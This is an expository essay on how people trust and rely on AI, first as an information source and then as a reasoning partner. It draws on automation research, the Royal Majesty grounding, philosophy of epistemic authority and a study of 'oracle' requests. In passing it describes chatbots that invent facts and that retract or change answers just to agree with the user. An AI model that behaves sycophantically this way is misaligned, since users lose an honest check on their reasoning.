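# Trust in AI as an Information Source and as a Reasoning Partner, and How to Calibrate Reliance

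## Trust, reliance and the two roles of AI

Trust in artificial intelligence is a person's expectation that an AI system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake could hurt them. More than a billion people use conversational AI each month, according to *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026). They ask chatbots, programs built on large language models that generate text, for facts and verdicts, and also use them to talk through problems. Most of the vocabulary for studying this trust comes from the psychology of automation, where researchers have studied for decades why pilots, ship's officers and plant operators rely on their machines too much or too little. Researchers call reliance calibrated or appropriate when people rely on a system about as much as its reliability on the task warrants.

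### An attitude and a behaviour

The usual starting point is a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*, which applied research on trust between people to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a colleague or an autopilot, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or following advice.

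Before Lee and See, some researchers used "trust" to mean an expectation, others a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few the exposure to risk that follows once a person has acted. Lee and See sorted these meanings with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may leave a trusted autopilot off because engaging it takes too long, and a researcher who infers trust from behaviour would mistake that time pressure for distrust. Usage still varies a little. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to an intention, but it also uses "reliance" to mean acting on the advice.

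### Misuse, disuse and the Royal Majesty

Reliance can fail in two ways, and the standard terms for them come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a good detector can produce many of them when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also goes off in 1 per cent of healthy cases. Over 10,000 checks, the operator gets roughly 100 false alarms and one real one. Parasuraman and Riley observe that designers often ignore how rare the fault is when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

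A stock example of misuse is the accident of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver separated, according to a *Safety Recommendation* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the Coast Guard. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot could not detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current. The map on the main console looked exactly as before. The receiver showed two small codes for the lost signal, but every watch officer testified that he had not seen the one marking the position as invalid.

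Over the next day the ship drifted some 17 miles off course. The Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes the last hours. At about 18:45 on 10 June the chief officer picked up a buoy on radar, roughly where he expected one from the map, and took it for the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Glare on the water kept him from confirming it by eye, and he did not tell the captain that he hadn't confirmed it. His successor on watch never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported lights that should not have been there, and then blue and white water ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At about 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about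 $7 million.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, and wrote that they had been "sailing the map display". It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's inaction. *On Your Watch*, a text on bridge automation, objects to the Board's description of the event as a "single-point" failure, arguing that accidents need several factors that are sufficient only in combination. That seems right, and the Board's own list of causes partly supports it. The loose cable caused harm only because the console hid the change and the officers discounted what the lookouts saw.

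### What well-matched trust looks like

The officers reasonably trusted the system, which had been highly reliable until then. Their trust roughly matched its average reliability but was far too high on one voyage. Lee and See have terms for this kind of mismatch.

Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a system and what it can do. If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 tax questions right, a user who expects 95 overtrusts it and one who expects 50 distrusts it. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the chatbot gets 95 per cent of simple questions right and 65 per cent of complicated ones, and the user expects 82 and 78. With equal numbers of each kind, the user's average expectation of 80 is correct, but the user will accept too many answers to complicated questions and waste time double-checking answers to simple ones.

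Trust is specific when it is tied to particular parts of a system and particular times. Functional specificity means trusting the parts of a system separately, as when someone lets a chatbot fix the grammar of a letter but looks up every law the letter cites. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the system's capability changes from moment to moment, which the officers on the Royal Majesty's bridge did not do. Their trust suited the system's past record. After the cable parted, that record was no longer a guide to how well the system was working, but their trust stayed the same because the console gave them no reason to revise it.

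Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that people need to adjust their trust. Performance is what the system does, including its record and demonstrated competence. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its makers built it and whether the present use falls within that intent. (The counterparts in trust between people are ability, integrity and benevolence.) The Royal Majesty's officers had plenty of evidence about performance but little grasp of process, and the NTSB noted that they lacked knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. Many chatbot users are probably in a similar position, having received many good answers with only a vague idea of how the program produced them. A user who wonders whether the company profits from keeping people in conversation is asking about purpose. According to Lee and See, trust tends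 to be volatile when it rests on only one of these bases, and additional bases make it more stable.

### Why trust is a poor guide to reliance

People who say they trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, their word for reliance, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low".

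*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), an earlier review of the same question, found a weighted average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence, with single results ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Trust therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in dependence (0.15 squared). It was a better predictor of how closely people watched the machine. The correlation with monitoring was −0.31, so people who trusted more tended to look less. That figure excludes one study that counted laborious requests for extra data instead of glances.

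The 0.71 comes from an experiment with six participants. The averages are also based on correlations across people, so they are weak evidence of what happens when one person's trust rises. Experiments that change a system's reliability come closer to testing this, and in these Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. The link may be tighter with AI advice than with older automation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's recommendation, so it accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

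Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires, since *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that two trust scales measure different things. Another reason is that using a system takes time and effort, and sometimes the effort outweighs the benefit. Very busy operators may also have to depend on a machine they doubt, although the few studies Patton found on workload gave mixed results. In Patton's own experiment with a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

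People can even rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used think-aloud sessions and interviews to study how students responded to answers from AI and from human experts. The students said they had little trust in AI, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, because social barriers kept them from asking. The interviews can't establish how common this pattern is among students generally, but they do show that users who say they are sceptical of AI are not necessarily cautious in using it.

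### A conclusion to take over, or material to think with

Unlike an autopilot, a chatbot can do at least two kinds of job, and what counts as well-placed trust differs between them. It is an information source when the user adopts a conclusion from it, such as a fact, a figure or a verdict. It is a reasoning partner when the user takes reasons, options or objections from it and uses them to work out a conclusion. The role depends on what the user does with the output, so even a single reply can serve as both.

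An American engineer with a job offer in Lisbon might first ask a chatbot which rule decides whether she can exclude her foreign salary from US income tax. One way to qualify is the physical presence test, which requires her to spend 330 full days in foreign countries within a period of 12 consecutive months, according to *Foreign earned income exclusion* from the IRS, the US tax authority. If she qualifies, she can exclude up to $132,900 for 2026, as the IRS explains in *Figuring the foreign earned income exclusion*.

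Now suppose the chatbot answers "183 days". That number appears in *Article 15* of the OECD's model tax treaty, where it helps to determine which of two countries may tax a worker's wages, along with conditions about who pays them. It is the wrong rule for her question. If she plans to spend ten weeks of every year at home, she will be abroad for at most 295 days a year, which is more than enough under the chatbot's rule but 35 days short under the correct one.

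Nothing in the wrong answer reveals the error, but she can catch it in a few minutes by checking the IRS page. Asking again might also help. For NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, three staff members put the same seven questions to three chatbots. The chatbots did well on questions with one correct answer but gave inconsistent answers when asked repeatedly. Sometimes the user introduces the error. In *Can you trust AI?*, a 2025 test for the British consumer organisation Which?, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT gave its advice without correcting the figure. Checking the official allowance would reveal this error too.

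Her second request is for help in weighing the move. The chatbot lists the higher salary, the career prospects and the appeal of living abroad. Even if each point is true, the reply can mislead her. It might leave out that her husband could not easily work in Portugal, or assume that she wants promotion more than time with her ageing father. (The chatbots in the NerdWallet test also made assumptions about who was asking and what that person wanted.) No official page lists the considerations that belong in her decision, so she has to find the fault in other ways. She can ask for the strongest case against going, check whether the priorities in the reply are her own, or talk to someone who knows the family. If she already wants to go, she may not try very hard, because people can scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes from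 earlier research. She may never learn whether she chose well, since she won't see how the other choice would have turned out.

This also changes what overreliance means. With the tax rule, she relied too much if she accepted a wrong answer, and researchers have built formulas for appropriate reliance on that criterion. Cheng and colleagues point out that the line between appropriate use and overreliance is less clear for subjective questions.

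The boundary between the roles is gradual. If the chatbot mentions that rents in Lisbon are low while helping her weigh the move, and she believes it, she has used it as an information source in the middle of a deliberation. Conversely, she could ask it to explain how the presence test counts travel days and then apply the test to her own calendar. Cheng and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they sorted personal questions by whether the user wanted a judgment from the AI or help in forming one. They called the first use an oracle and described it to participants as "Tell me what to think or do"; they described the second as "Help me work it out myself". When a message seemed to fit more than one role, the two expert annotators were to pick the dominant one. Choosing among eight roles and "none", they reached substantial but imperfect agreement, 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance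 and 1 is perfect.

The wording of a request only hints at how the user will use the answer. The engineer may ask for pros and cons, then accept the job just because the list of pros is longer. Or she may ask whether to take the job, dislike the answer, and realize from her reaction what she wanted.

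## What justifies believing an AI's answer, and what justifies reasoning with it

If the engineer believes the 183-day rule because the chatbot stated it, her belief is justified only if the chatbot is a good enough source. Philosophers disagree about what "good enough" means for a machine. When the chatbot gives her an argument against moving to Lisbon, she can judge the argument for herself, and its source doesn't matter except for any facts it relies on. Philosophers have written less about borrowing arguments from a machine, but an idea from the literature on authority fits that case well.

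### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers often use "trust" more narrowly than Lee and See, for whom an operator can trust an autopilot. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) draws an influential contrast between people, who can betray our trust, and devices, which can only disappoint us. Pritchard's *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026) illustrates the difference between relying and trusting with a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits has good reason to rely on the adviser's figures without trusting the adviser.

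Pritchard proposes that trusting an informant as a person requires, at a minimum, that the informant present what they believe to be true. Liars fail this condition even when their statements happen to be correct. So does a teacher in an example Pritchard borrows from Jennifer Lackey, a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it but believes none of it. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons, yet Pritchard expects that a pupil who found out would feel betrayed. Generative AI imitates human reasoning after training on vast amounts of human text, but in Pritchard's view it does not understand its own output. Like a thermometer, it therefore has no beliefs to present or conceal, so it cannot be insincere.

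Some researchers dispute the claim about understanding, as Pritchard acknowledges. Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by arguing from responsibility. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that trust requires agents who can take responsibility, so scientists can rely on AI but not trust it. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. This version is easier to apply because it doesn't require settling what language models understand. For example, a hospital can take responsibility for the mistakes of its diagnostic software, which the software can't do itself.

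But the pupils of the creationist teacher do learn about evolution. Someone who asks a chatbot how many days she must spend abroad needs an answer that is likely to be right, and it matters little whether the chatbot could betray her. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, takes this view. It argues that an AI system need not understand the truth as long as it tracks it reliably, and that trust in the system should rest on demonstrable competence, on whether others can test its claims, and on good intellectual conduct.

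### A reliable source that could easily be wrong

Pritchard's more ambitious argument is that generative AI fails even as an object of reliance. It accepts that AI is usually right, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Relying on something for an outcome is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur.
2. A high success rate does not guarantee safety.
3. Generative AI has a high success rate, but any given answer could easily be false.
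4. So relying on generative AI for true answers is inappropriate, and it is untrustworthy.
5. Knowledge requires safety too. A belief that could easily have been false, given how someone formed it, is not knowledge.
6. So nobody gains knowledge just by trusting generative AI.

One argument holds that a high success rate is not enough to justify trust. Its example is a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but, because of a design flaw, very nearly fails on every jump. Similarly, a high probability of being right is not enough for knowledge. Someone who concludes from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they don't know it has lost, as they would if they read the result in a respected newspaper.

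Chatbots sometimes present fabricated facts and sources as real, and these hallucinations are evidence that AI answers could easily be false. A chatbot usually withdraws such a claim as soon as the user objects, whereas a deceiver would presumably defend it. Pritchard takes this as a sign of what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", meaning that, for the program, accuracy is the default but not a necessary part of a good answer. A confused expert, by contrast, is at least trying to be accurate. Similarly, in image recognition, a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct description of a picture into a wildly wrong one.

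The parachute example supports the argument less well than it seems to. A failure rate of 1 per cent is intolerable in a parachute because the failure is fatal, but it would be excellent in a restaurant guide. Pritchard points out that parachutes have a reserve, and takes this to show that jumpers want safety and not just good odds. But a reserve also improves the odds. If each canopy fails once in 100 jumps and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 jumps.

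The lottery is a better example, because a newspaper could misprint results more often than a given ticket wins, and most people would still say that its reader knows that the ticket lost. Something besides probability seems to matter for knowledge. But acting on the odds can still be reasonable. A ticket holder does nothing wrong by planning next year's budget on the assumption that the ticket won't win. Pritchard replies that we would be appalled if a friend tore up our ticket because of the odds, but tearing it up risks a fortune and gains nothing. So the lottery supports the claim about knowledge in step 5 but gives little support to the claim about reliance in step 1.

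Step 3 is also too broad. A chatbot could easily be wrong about the page on which an obscure author makes a remark, but not about the capital of France. Whether an answer is safe depends on the system and the kind of question, so a verdict on generative AI as a whole leaves out most of what a user needs to know. Pritchard could respond that users can't tell safe answers from unsafe ones, because chatbots state fabrications as fluently as facts. This is a serious problem of resolution, in Lee and See's sense, but users can reduce it by learning where a system fails.

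Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that a sound inductive basis, such as a good record, can make it appropriate to trust an AI that nobody can explain. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opaque systems undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even if the systems are very reliable. Both may be right, because a doctor could be justified in acting on a diagnosis without knowing that it is correct, if the AI's record is good and waiting is dangerous.

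Pritchard makes an exception for people who check an AI's claims or have independent support for them. They can gain knowledge with its help, as the engineer can by reading the IRS page after asking the chatbot. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, similarly holds that people can learn from careless AI output when its truth is within their "epistemic reach", meaning that they can tell for themselves whether it is true. This exception covers much of what a reasoning partner does. If the engineer reads in a chatbot's reply that she has forgotten her husband's career, she can see at once that this is right, so it does no harm that the chatbot generates text without regard for truth. Even if Pritchard's argument succeeds, it applies to AI as an information source.

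### Expert, instrument or authority

People have established ways of judging familiar sources, such as asking about a doctor's training or comparing one clock with another. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys such strategies and argues that chatbots present a novel challenge. Part of the difficulty is that chatbots resemble both tools and experts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people do not usually treat calculators, maps and clocks as authorities in the way they treat experts, since such tools have no expertise, judgment or responsibility. Chatbots, however, write like experts, which seems to encourage users to rely on the text without checking it.

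An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone in a much better position than you to know about a subject. Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority* that the gap must be substantial. If one person is right 80 per cent of the time and another 78 per cent, neither is normally an authority for the other. Authority is also relative to a subject, a time and an epistemic good, such as knowledge or understanding. It does not require expertise, so a friend who phones from another continent to say it is sunny there is an authority on that point without being a meteorologist. Under one of Jäger's definitions, an authority must also be "able, and prepared, to help" the other person reach their epistemic goals.

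Conventional accounts of epistemic authority exclude machines by requiring an authority to hold beliefs or to give testimony, which most philosophers think involves an intention to communicate. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), argues for changing the definition. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald observes that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or offer no testimony, and that AI systems structurally resemble human authorities in many ways. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists several such similarities. Some systems outperform specialists in narrow fields, they fill advisory roles that experts used to fill, and laypeople can't follow how they reach their results, just as most patients can't follow a radiologist's reasoning. On Hauswald's revised definition, an authority is anything that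 indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should adopt the attitude it suggests.

Bell objects that this definition is too broad. Tree rings indicate a tree's age very reliably, but nobody thinks of them as an authority on it. The objection works against the definition, but adding Jäger's requirement that an authority be "prepared to help" might repair it. Unlike tree rings, a chatbot answers the question put to it and can restate an answer that the user did not follow. Some AI systems could therefore meet the requirement, if "prepared to help" can describe what a system does without implying goodwill.

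Mizrahi (2025) raises a different objection in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, arguing that language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Hauswald has responded in *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, and the question in the title is a good one. Accountability matters partly because it gives human experts a reason to be careful, which makes them more likely to be right. Where testing can establish directly that a system is right, its lack of accountability is a weaker reason to disbelieve it, though still a strong reason to want a person who will answer for the consequences.

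Researchers also disagree about whether people should trust AI as laypeople trust experts. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, argues that they should not. Experts and AI systems are both opaque to outsiders, but Boisseau disputes that this makes both of them "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They also think AI may be a new case in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" are not mutually exclusive. Their reply makes it matter less for trust whether Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) are right to argue, in *Experts or Authorities*, that AI cannot have genuine expertise because expertise requires understanding. An AI could lack expertise in that demanding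 sense and still be much more likely than the user to get the answer right.

People have different grounds for believing an instrument and believing a human expert. A laboratory checks a thermometer against known temperatures and then relies on it within the tested range. That procedure works well for a program that reads one type of scan, but badly for a chatbot, which takes questions on any subject, including many that nobody has tested. People judge a human expert by looking at credentials, asking other experts, and asking for reasons. Boisseau is right that these grounds do not extend to machines merely because machines are opaque. An expert's private reasoning is opaque too, but the expert has passed examinations and works among colleagues who notice mistakes.

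Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) argue in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* that doctors should treat medical AI as an instrument for now, because it supplies statistical correlations and doctors want to know causes. This argument is stronger for some medical questions than for others. A correlation may be all a doctor needs to judge whether a lump is malignant, but choosing a treatment requires knowing what the treatment would cause.

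Bell's own proposal is to keep the definitions unchanged and reason about an AI as if it were a human informant, except where a relevant difference prevents this. A layperson choosing between two human experts can consider their past records, their interests and biases, and whether other experts agree. Bell thinks the same considerations apply to choosing between two AI systems. This is sensible advice, but agreement between two chatbots adds little if they learned from much of the same text, because they may repeat the same mistake.

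### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Someone who has found an authority still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, argues that the layperson should adopt the authority's belief and let it replace all their own reasons on the matter, rather than weigh it against what they thought before. Philosophers call this view preemption, and Lange calls the corresponding view of machines "AI Preemptionism".

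The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. If an authority is right more often than you are, compromising between its judgment and yours will tend to lower your accuracy. For example, if an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a user is right on 70, with unrelated errors, they will disagree on about 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. The user would get 90 right by always following the AI, but about 80 by tossing a coin to settle each disagreement.

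However, this calculation leaves out the user's ability to spot the AI's errors. The AI is wrong in seven of the 34 disagreements, and a user who could recognise some of those cases would do better than 90. If she correctly overruled it five times and wrongly overruled it twice, she would get 93. Preemption is therefore the best policy only for people who can't tell when the authority is wrong.

Defenders of preemption allow that authorities sometimes make mistakes. In a case Jäger takes from Zagzebski, a doctor whose advice has always been sound suddenly tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, and the patient should stop treating her as an authority. Thomas Grundmann, another preemptionist, argues that laypeople can always check for warning signs that they can recognize without expertise in the field, such as disagreement among authorities, errors of logic, or a conflict with established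 results elsewhere. On this version, laypeople can still use evidence to decide whom to believe, but once they have accepted an authority, they should not weigh evidence against the authority's verdict.

Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. One is that authorities can overlook reasons a layperson has. An AI's impressive record may lead users to assume it has already considered everything they know. Another is that deference can trap people in a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. Human authorities sometimes reveal their faults by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but AI systems lack these clear warning signs. A further objection is that people who give up their own reasons can lose the grounds for their beliefs. A doctor who drops her own assessment in favour of an unexplained diagnosis,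 for example, no longer has any medical grounds for what she believes.

These points apply better to a program that reads scans than to a chatbot, which will give reasons when asked and often hedges. But those reasons may not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer, and its hedges are useful only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's output joins the user's own reasons as one more piece of evidence, though often a weighty one. Lange turns this into a rule. The user defers by default to a recognised artificial authority but withholds or reconsiders deference under any of four conditions:

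- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, as when a program tested on adults' scans receives a child's.
- **Evidence of unreliability.** The system shows a systematic bias or keeps making the same errors.
- **A conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

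The rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Both Lange's rule and Grundmann's version of preemption let people stop deferring when other authorities disagree, and under both an ordinary user in an ordinary case accepts the verdict. The clearest difference is Lange's condition on novel evidence, which lets the user's own knowledge of the subject count against the AI, though Lange does not say how much. The rule also covers few current systems, because Lange thinks few qualify as authorities. Some medical imaging programs come close because they have gone through rigorous clinical validation for a well-defined task.

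Another argument for the total evidence view is that it keeps people in practice. A doctor who has to watch for these four conditions continues to use her own judgment. If she always deferred, she might gradually lose the ability to notice mistakes.

### When the AI already knows what you know

The choice between preemption and total evidence can make a large difference to a single decision. In a hypothetical clinic, half of all lumps of a certain kind are malignant. An AI that looks only at scans flags 90 per cent of the malignant lumps and 10 per cent of the benign ones. Among 2,000 patients, it will flag 900 with malignant lumps and 100 with benign ones, so a flagged lump has 9 to 1 odds of being malignant, a probability of 90 per cent. A doctor who practises preemption accepts that figure without weighing any other evidence.

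Her patient has also had a blood test, and it came back clear. Clear results occur in 4 per cent of malignant cases and 80 per cent of benign ones, so a clear result favours a benign lump by 20 to 1. If the test and the AI's reading are unrelated except through the nature of the lump, 36 of the 900 flagged patients with malignant lumps will have a clear test, and so will 80 of the 100 with benign ones. That leaves 36 malignant lumps among 116 patients, or about 31 per cent. The same result follows from multiplying the odds:

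9/1 × 1/20 = 9/20, and 9 / (9 + 20) ≈ 0.31

A doctor who ignored the blood test would be badly wrong about these patients, most of whom have benign lumps.

The calculation changes if the AI had already taken the blood result in the patient's file into account when it reported odds of 9 to 1. Because the clear test divides the odds by 20, the AI must have found evidence in the scan worth 180 to 1. If the doctor divides by 20 again, she counts the test twice and puts the chance that the lump is malignant at 31 per cent, when it is really 90 per cent. Preemption gives the right answer here, and so does a careful version of the total evidence view, since the blood test is no longer independent evidence.

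The overlap is often partial. If the AI had seen only a rough summary of the blood test, worth a factor of 4, the doctor would still have a factor of 5 to apply. The odds would then be 9 to 5, or a probability of about 64 per cent.

So the right response depends on what information the AI has already used. This is easy to establish for a program that receives only scans, but harder for a chatbot, because users know what they typed but not what its training covered. A well-known medical finding has probably already influenced the answer, and a user who adds it again may be counting it twice. The engineer's father has started to forget appointments, but this has not influenced the answer unless she mentioned it. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing reason and asking for a new assessment. This can work, but the chatbot might change its answer only to agree with the user.

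### An authority that improves understanding

Preemption and total evidence both address how much an AI's verdict should count, but a person who wants to think something through may not want a verdict. The lecture slides *Credible LLMs* (2025) distinguish advice meant to give potentially conclusive reasons for action from advice meant to give reasons relevant to a person's own deliberation. The second kind of advice calls for a different kind of authority.

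Jäger, who rejects preemption, describes a "Socratic" authority, whose task is to improve the other person's understanding. Of the philosophical accounts of authority, this one comes closest to describing a reasoning partner. It also exposes a weakness in preemption, because it is hard to gain understanding by replacing one's own reasons. If the engineer drops all her own considerations and believes that she should stay in America because the chatbot concluded so, she may be right, but she can't explain why. To understand the decision, she has to see for herself how the salary, her husband's work and her father's age bear on one another.

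A reliable source, such as an accurate thermometer, can be useful without explaining anything. A Socratic authority has to give reasons that really support the conclusion and that the other person can follow and test. Jäger notes that authorities who serve laypeople need communicative skills and intellectual and didactic virtues as well as knowledge of their subject, and that too large a gap between authority and layperson can stop the layperson from benefiting at all. A specialist who speaks only in technical terms may be reliable but teach a beginner nothing.

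Such an authority also has to work out what the other person already thinks. If the engineer plans her visits home around the 183-day rule, a good source will give her the 330-day rule, but a good partner will notice that she has confused which country may tax her wages with whether she can exclude them from US tax, and will help her separate the two questions. Otherwise she may make the same mistake with the next rule she reads.

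A reasoning partner must also respond well to objections. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* argues that practical trust depends less on seeing inside a system than on whether it behaves coherently, responds to challenges and corrects itself when prompted. People earn trust in the same way. This standard suits a reasoning partner better than a source, but it should require the partner to accept good objections and reject bad ones, because a chatbot that withdraws every claim under pressure also "corrects itself" and is useless for testing an idea.

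A list of true points can still mislead by omission, so a reasoning partner has to choose well what to mention. It sometimes also has to hold back its own conclusion, because a person who hears it at the start may stop looking for reasons.

A reasoning partner can be less reliable than a source and still be useful. If a chatbot raises ten objections to the engineer's plan and six are silly, she can discard the six and keep the four, whereas a source that was wrong six times out of ten would be worthless to her. This works only if she can tell the silly objections from the good ones. She probably can when they concern her own family, but may well not be able to when they concern Portuguese pension law. In that case she is relying on the chatbot as a source, even if the exchange feels like a discussion.

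People can also easily mistake a fluent explanation for understanding. Lange mentions a warning by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett about "illusions of understanding", in which experts falsely believe they still have expertise that AI has taken over. One way to check for understanding is to change the case and reason about it without the chatbot. The engineer, for example, should be able to explain how her decision would be affected if the Lisbon firm cut its offer by a fifth, and why.

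## Which role people give AI, and how their trust differs

The engineer with the job offer in Lisbon can ask a chatbot whether to take it, or ask what someone in her position should consider. Cheng and colleagues call the first request oracle use, a term they reserve for personal questions with no agreed right answer. In September 2026, they published data on how often people make such requests in more than 200,000 real prompts, along with an experiment on whether people also ask them of a human partner.

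### Four ways to ask for a verdict

The researchers distinguish four tasks: understanding oneself or others, judging conduct, choosing what to do, and expressing oneself to someone. Each task has one oracle role and one alternative role.

| Task | Oracle role | Example | Alternative role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Interpreter | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
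| Judging conduct | Evaluator | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker | "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | Strategist | "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor | "Can you make my email more concise" |

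Understanding and judging concern what the user believes, and choosing and writing concern what the user does. The scheme leaves out factual questions, coding, fiction, business letters, and messages that only describe a situation or a feeling, because readers cannot tell from the text of such messages alone whether the person wants advice. The counts may therefore miss some oracle use.

The ghost-writer role fits the scheme least well. Someone who asks for a message saying she can't come has already made the decision, and the AI only chooses the words. The researchers included the role because a vague request lets the AI decide what to mention and what to omit. They repeated their analyses without the two writing roles, and the main trends held.

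Because 200,000 messages were too many to label by hand, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used definitions and examples of the eight roles to assign each message to one of them or to none. To check its labels, two people independently labelled 219 messages, a sample that over-represented the rarer roles. The model matched one person on 72 per cent of the messages and the other on 74 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing. On a scale that corrects for chance, its agreement with the two people was 0.67 and 0.71, about the same as their agreement with each other.

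The model's labels are least reliable for the interpreter role. One annotator agreed with nine of its 30 interpreter labels and the other with 14, and they labelled most of the rest as evaluator or no role. The model seems to assign this role by topic. For example, it labelled a question about whether a relationship would improve as interpreter, although both annotators read it as a request for a prediction, which belongs under evaluator. The model distinguishes oracle use from everything else more reliably. Each annotator agreed with 94 of its 120 oracle labels, or 78 per cent.

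### How often people ask for one

The prompts came from three sources. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, which the researchers filtered to about 60,000 prompts with some personal element. ThoughtTrace contains about 8,500 more recent prompts from 1,058 people. The third source was 140,834 messages from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories. Personal questions of the relevant kind made up 38 per cent of the ThoughtTrace prompts but only about 22 per cent of the donors' messages, even though the researchers had recruited donors who regularly used AI for personal matters.

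In both public collections, people asked for a verdict in over 90 per cent of their questions about beliefs. When choosing what to do, they asked for a decision about 45 per cent of the time and for options otherwise. When they wanted help expressing themselves, they asked the AI to write the text slightly more often than they asked it to edit their own.

Labelling errors probably do not explain the 90 per cent figure. In the 219 messages checked, the model found 69 belief-related questions and labelled 60 of them (87 per cent) as oracle use. One annotator labelled 53 of 54 (98 per cent) as oracle use and the other 48 of 57 (84 per cent), so the model's share lies between theirs.

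The 90 per cent figure is good evidence of how people phrase personal questions to an AI, but the researchers did not measure how many people adopt the answer. People also ask their friends "Is she upset?", and hardly anyone asks a friend to list several possible interpretations. A blunt question to an AI can start a long conversation in which the user does most of the thinking.

The donors' histories go back as far as December 2022. Over that time, the odds that a personal question was oracle use rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). At that rate, a donor who asked for a verdict in half of her personal questions one year would do so in about 58 per cent the next. The estimate compares each donor with their own earlier messages, so new people joining the pool can't explain the rise. Requests for interpretations and decisions grew, while requests for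 options shrank.

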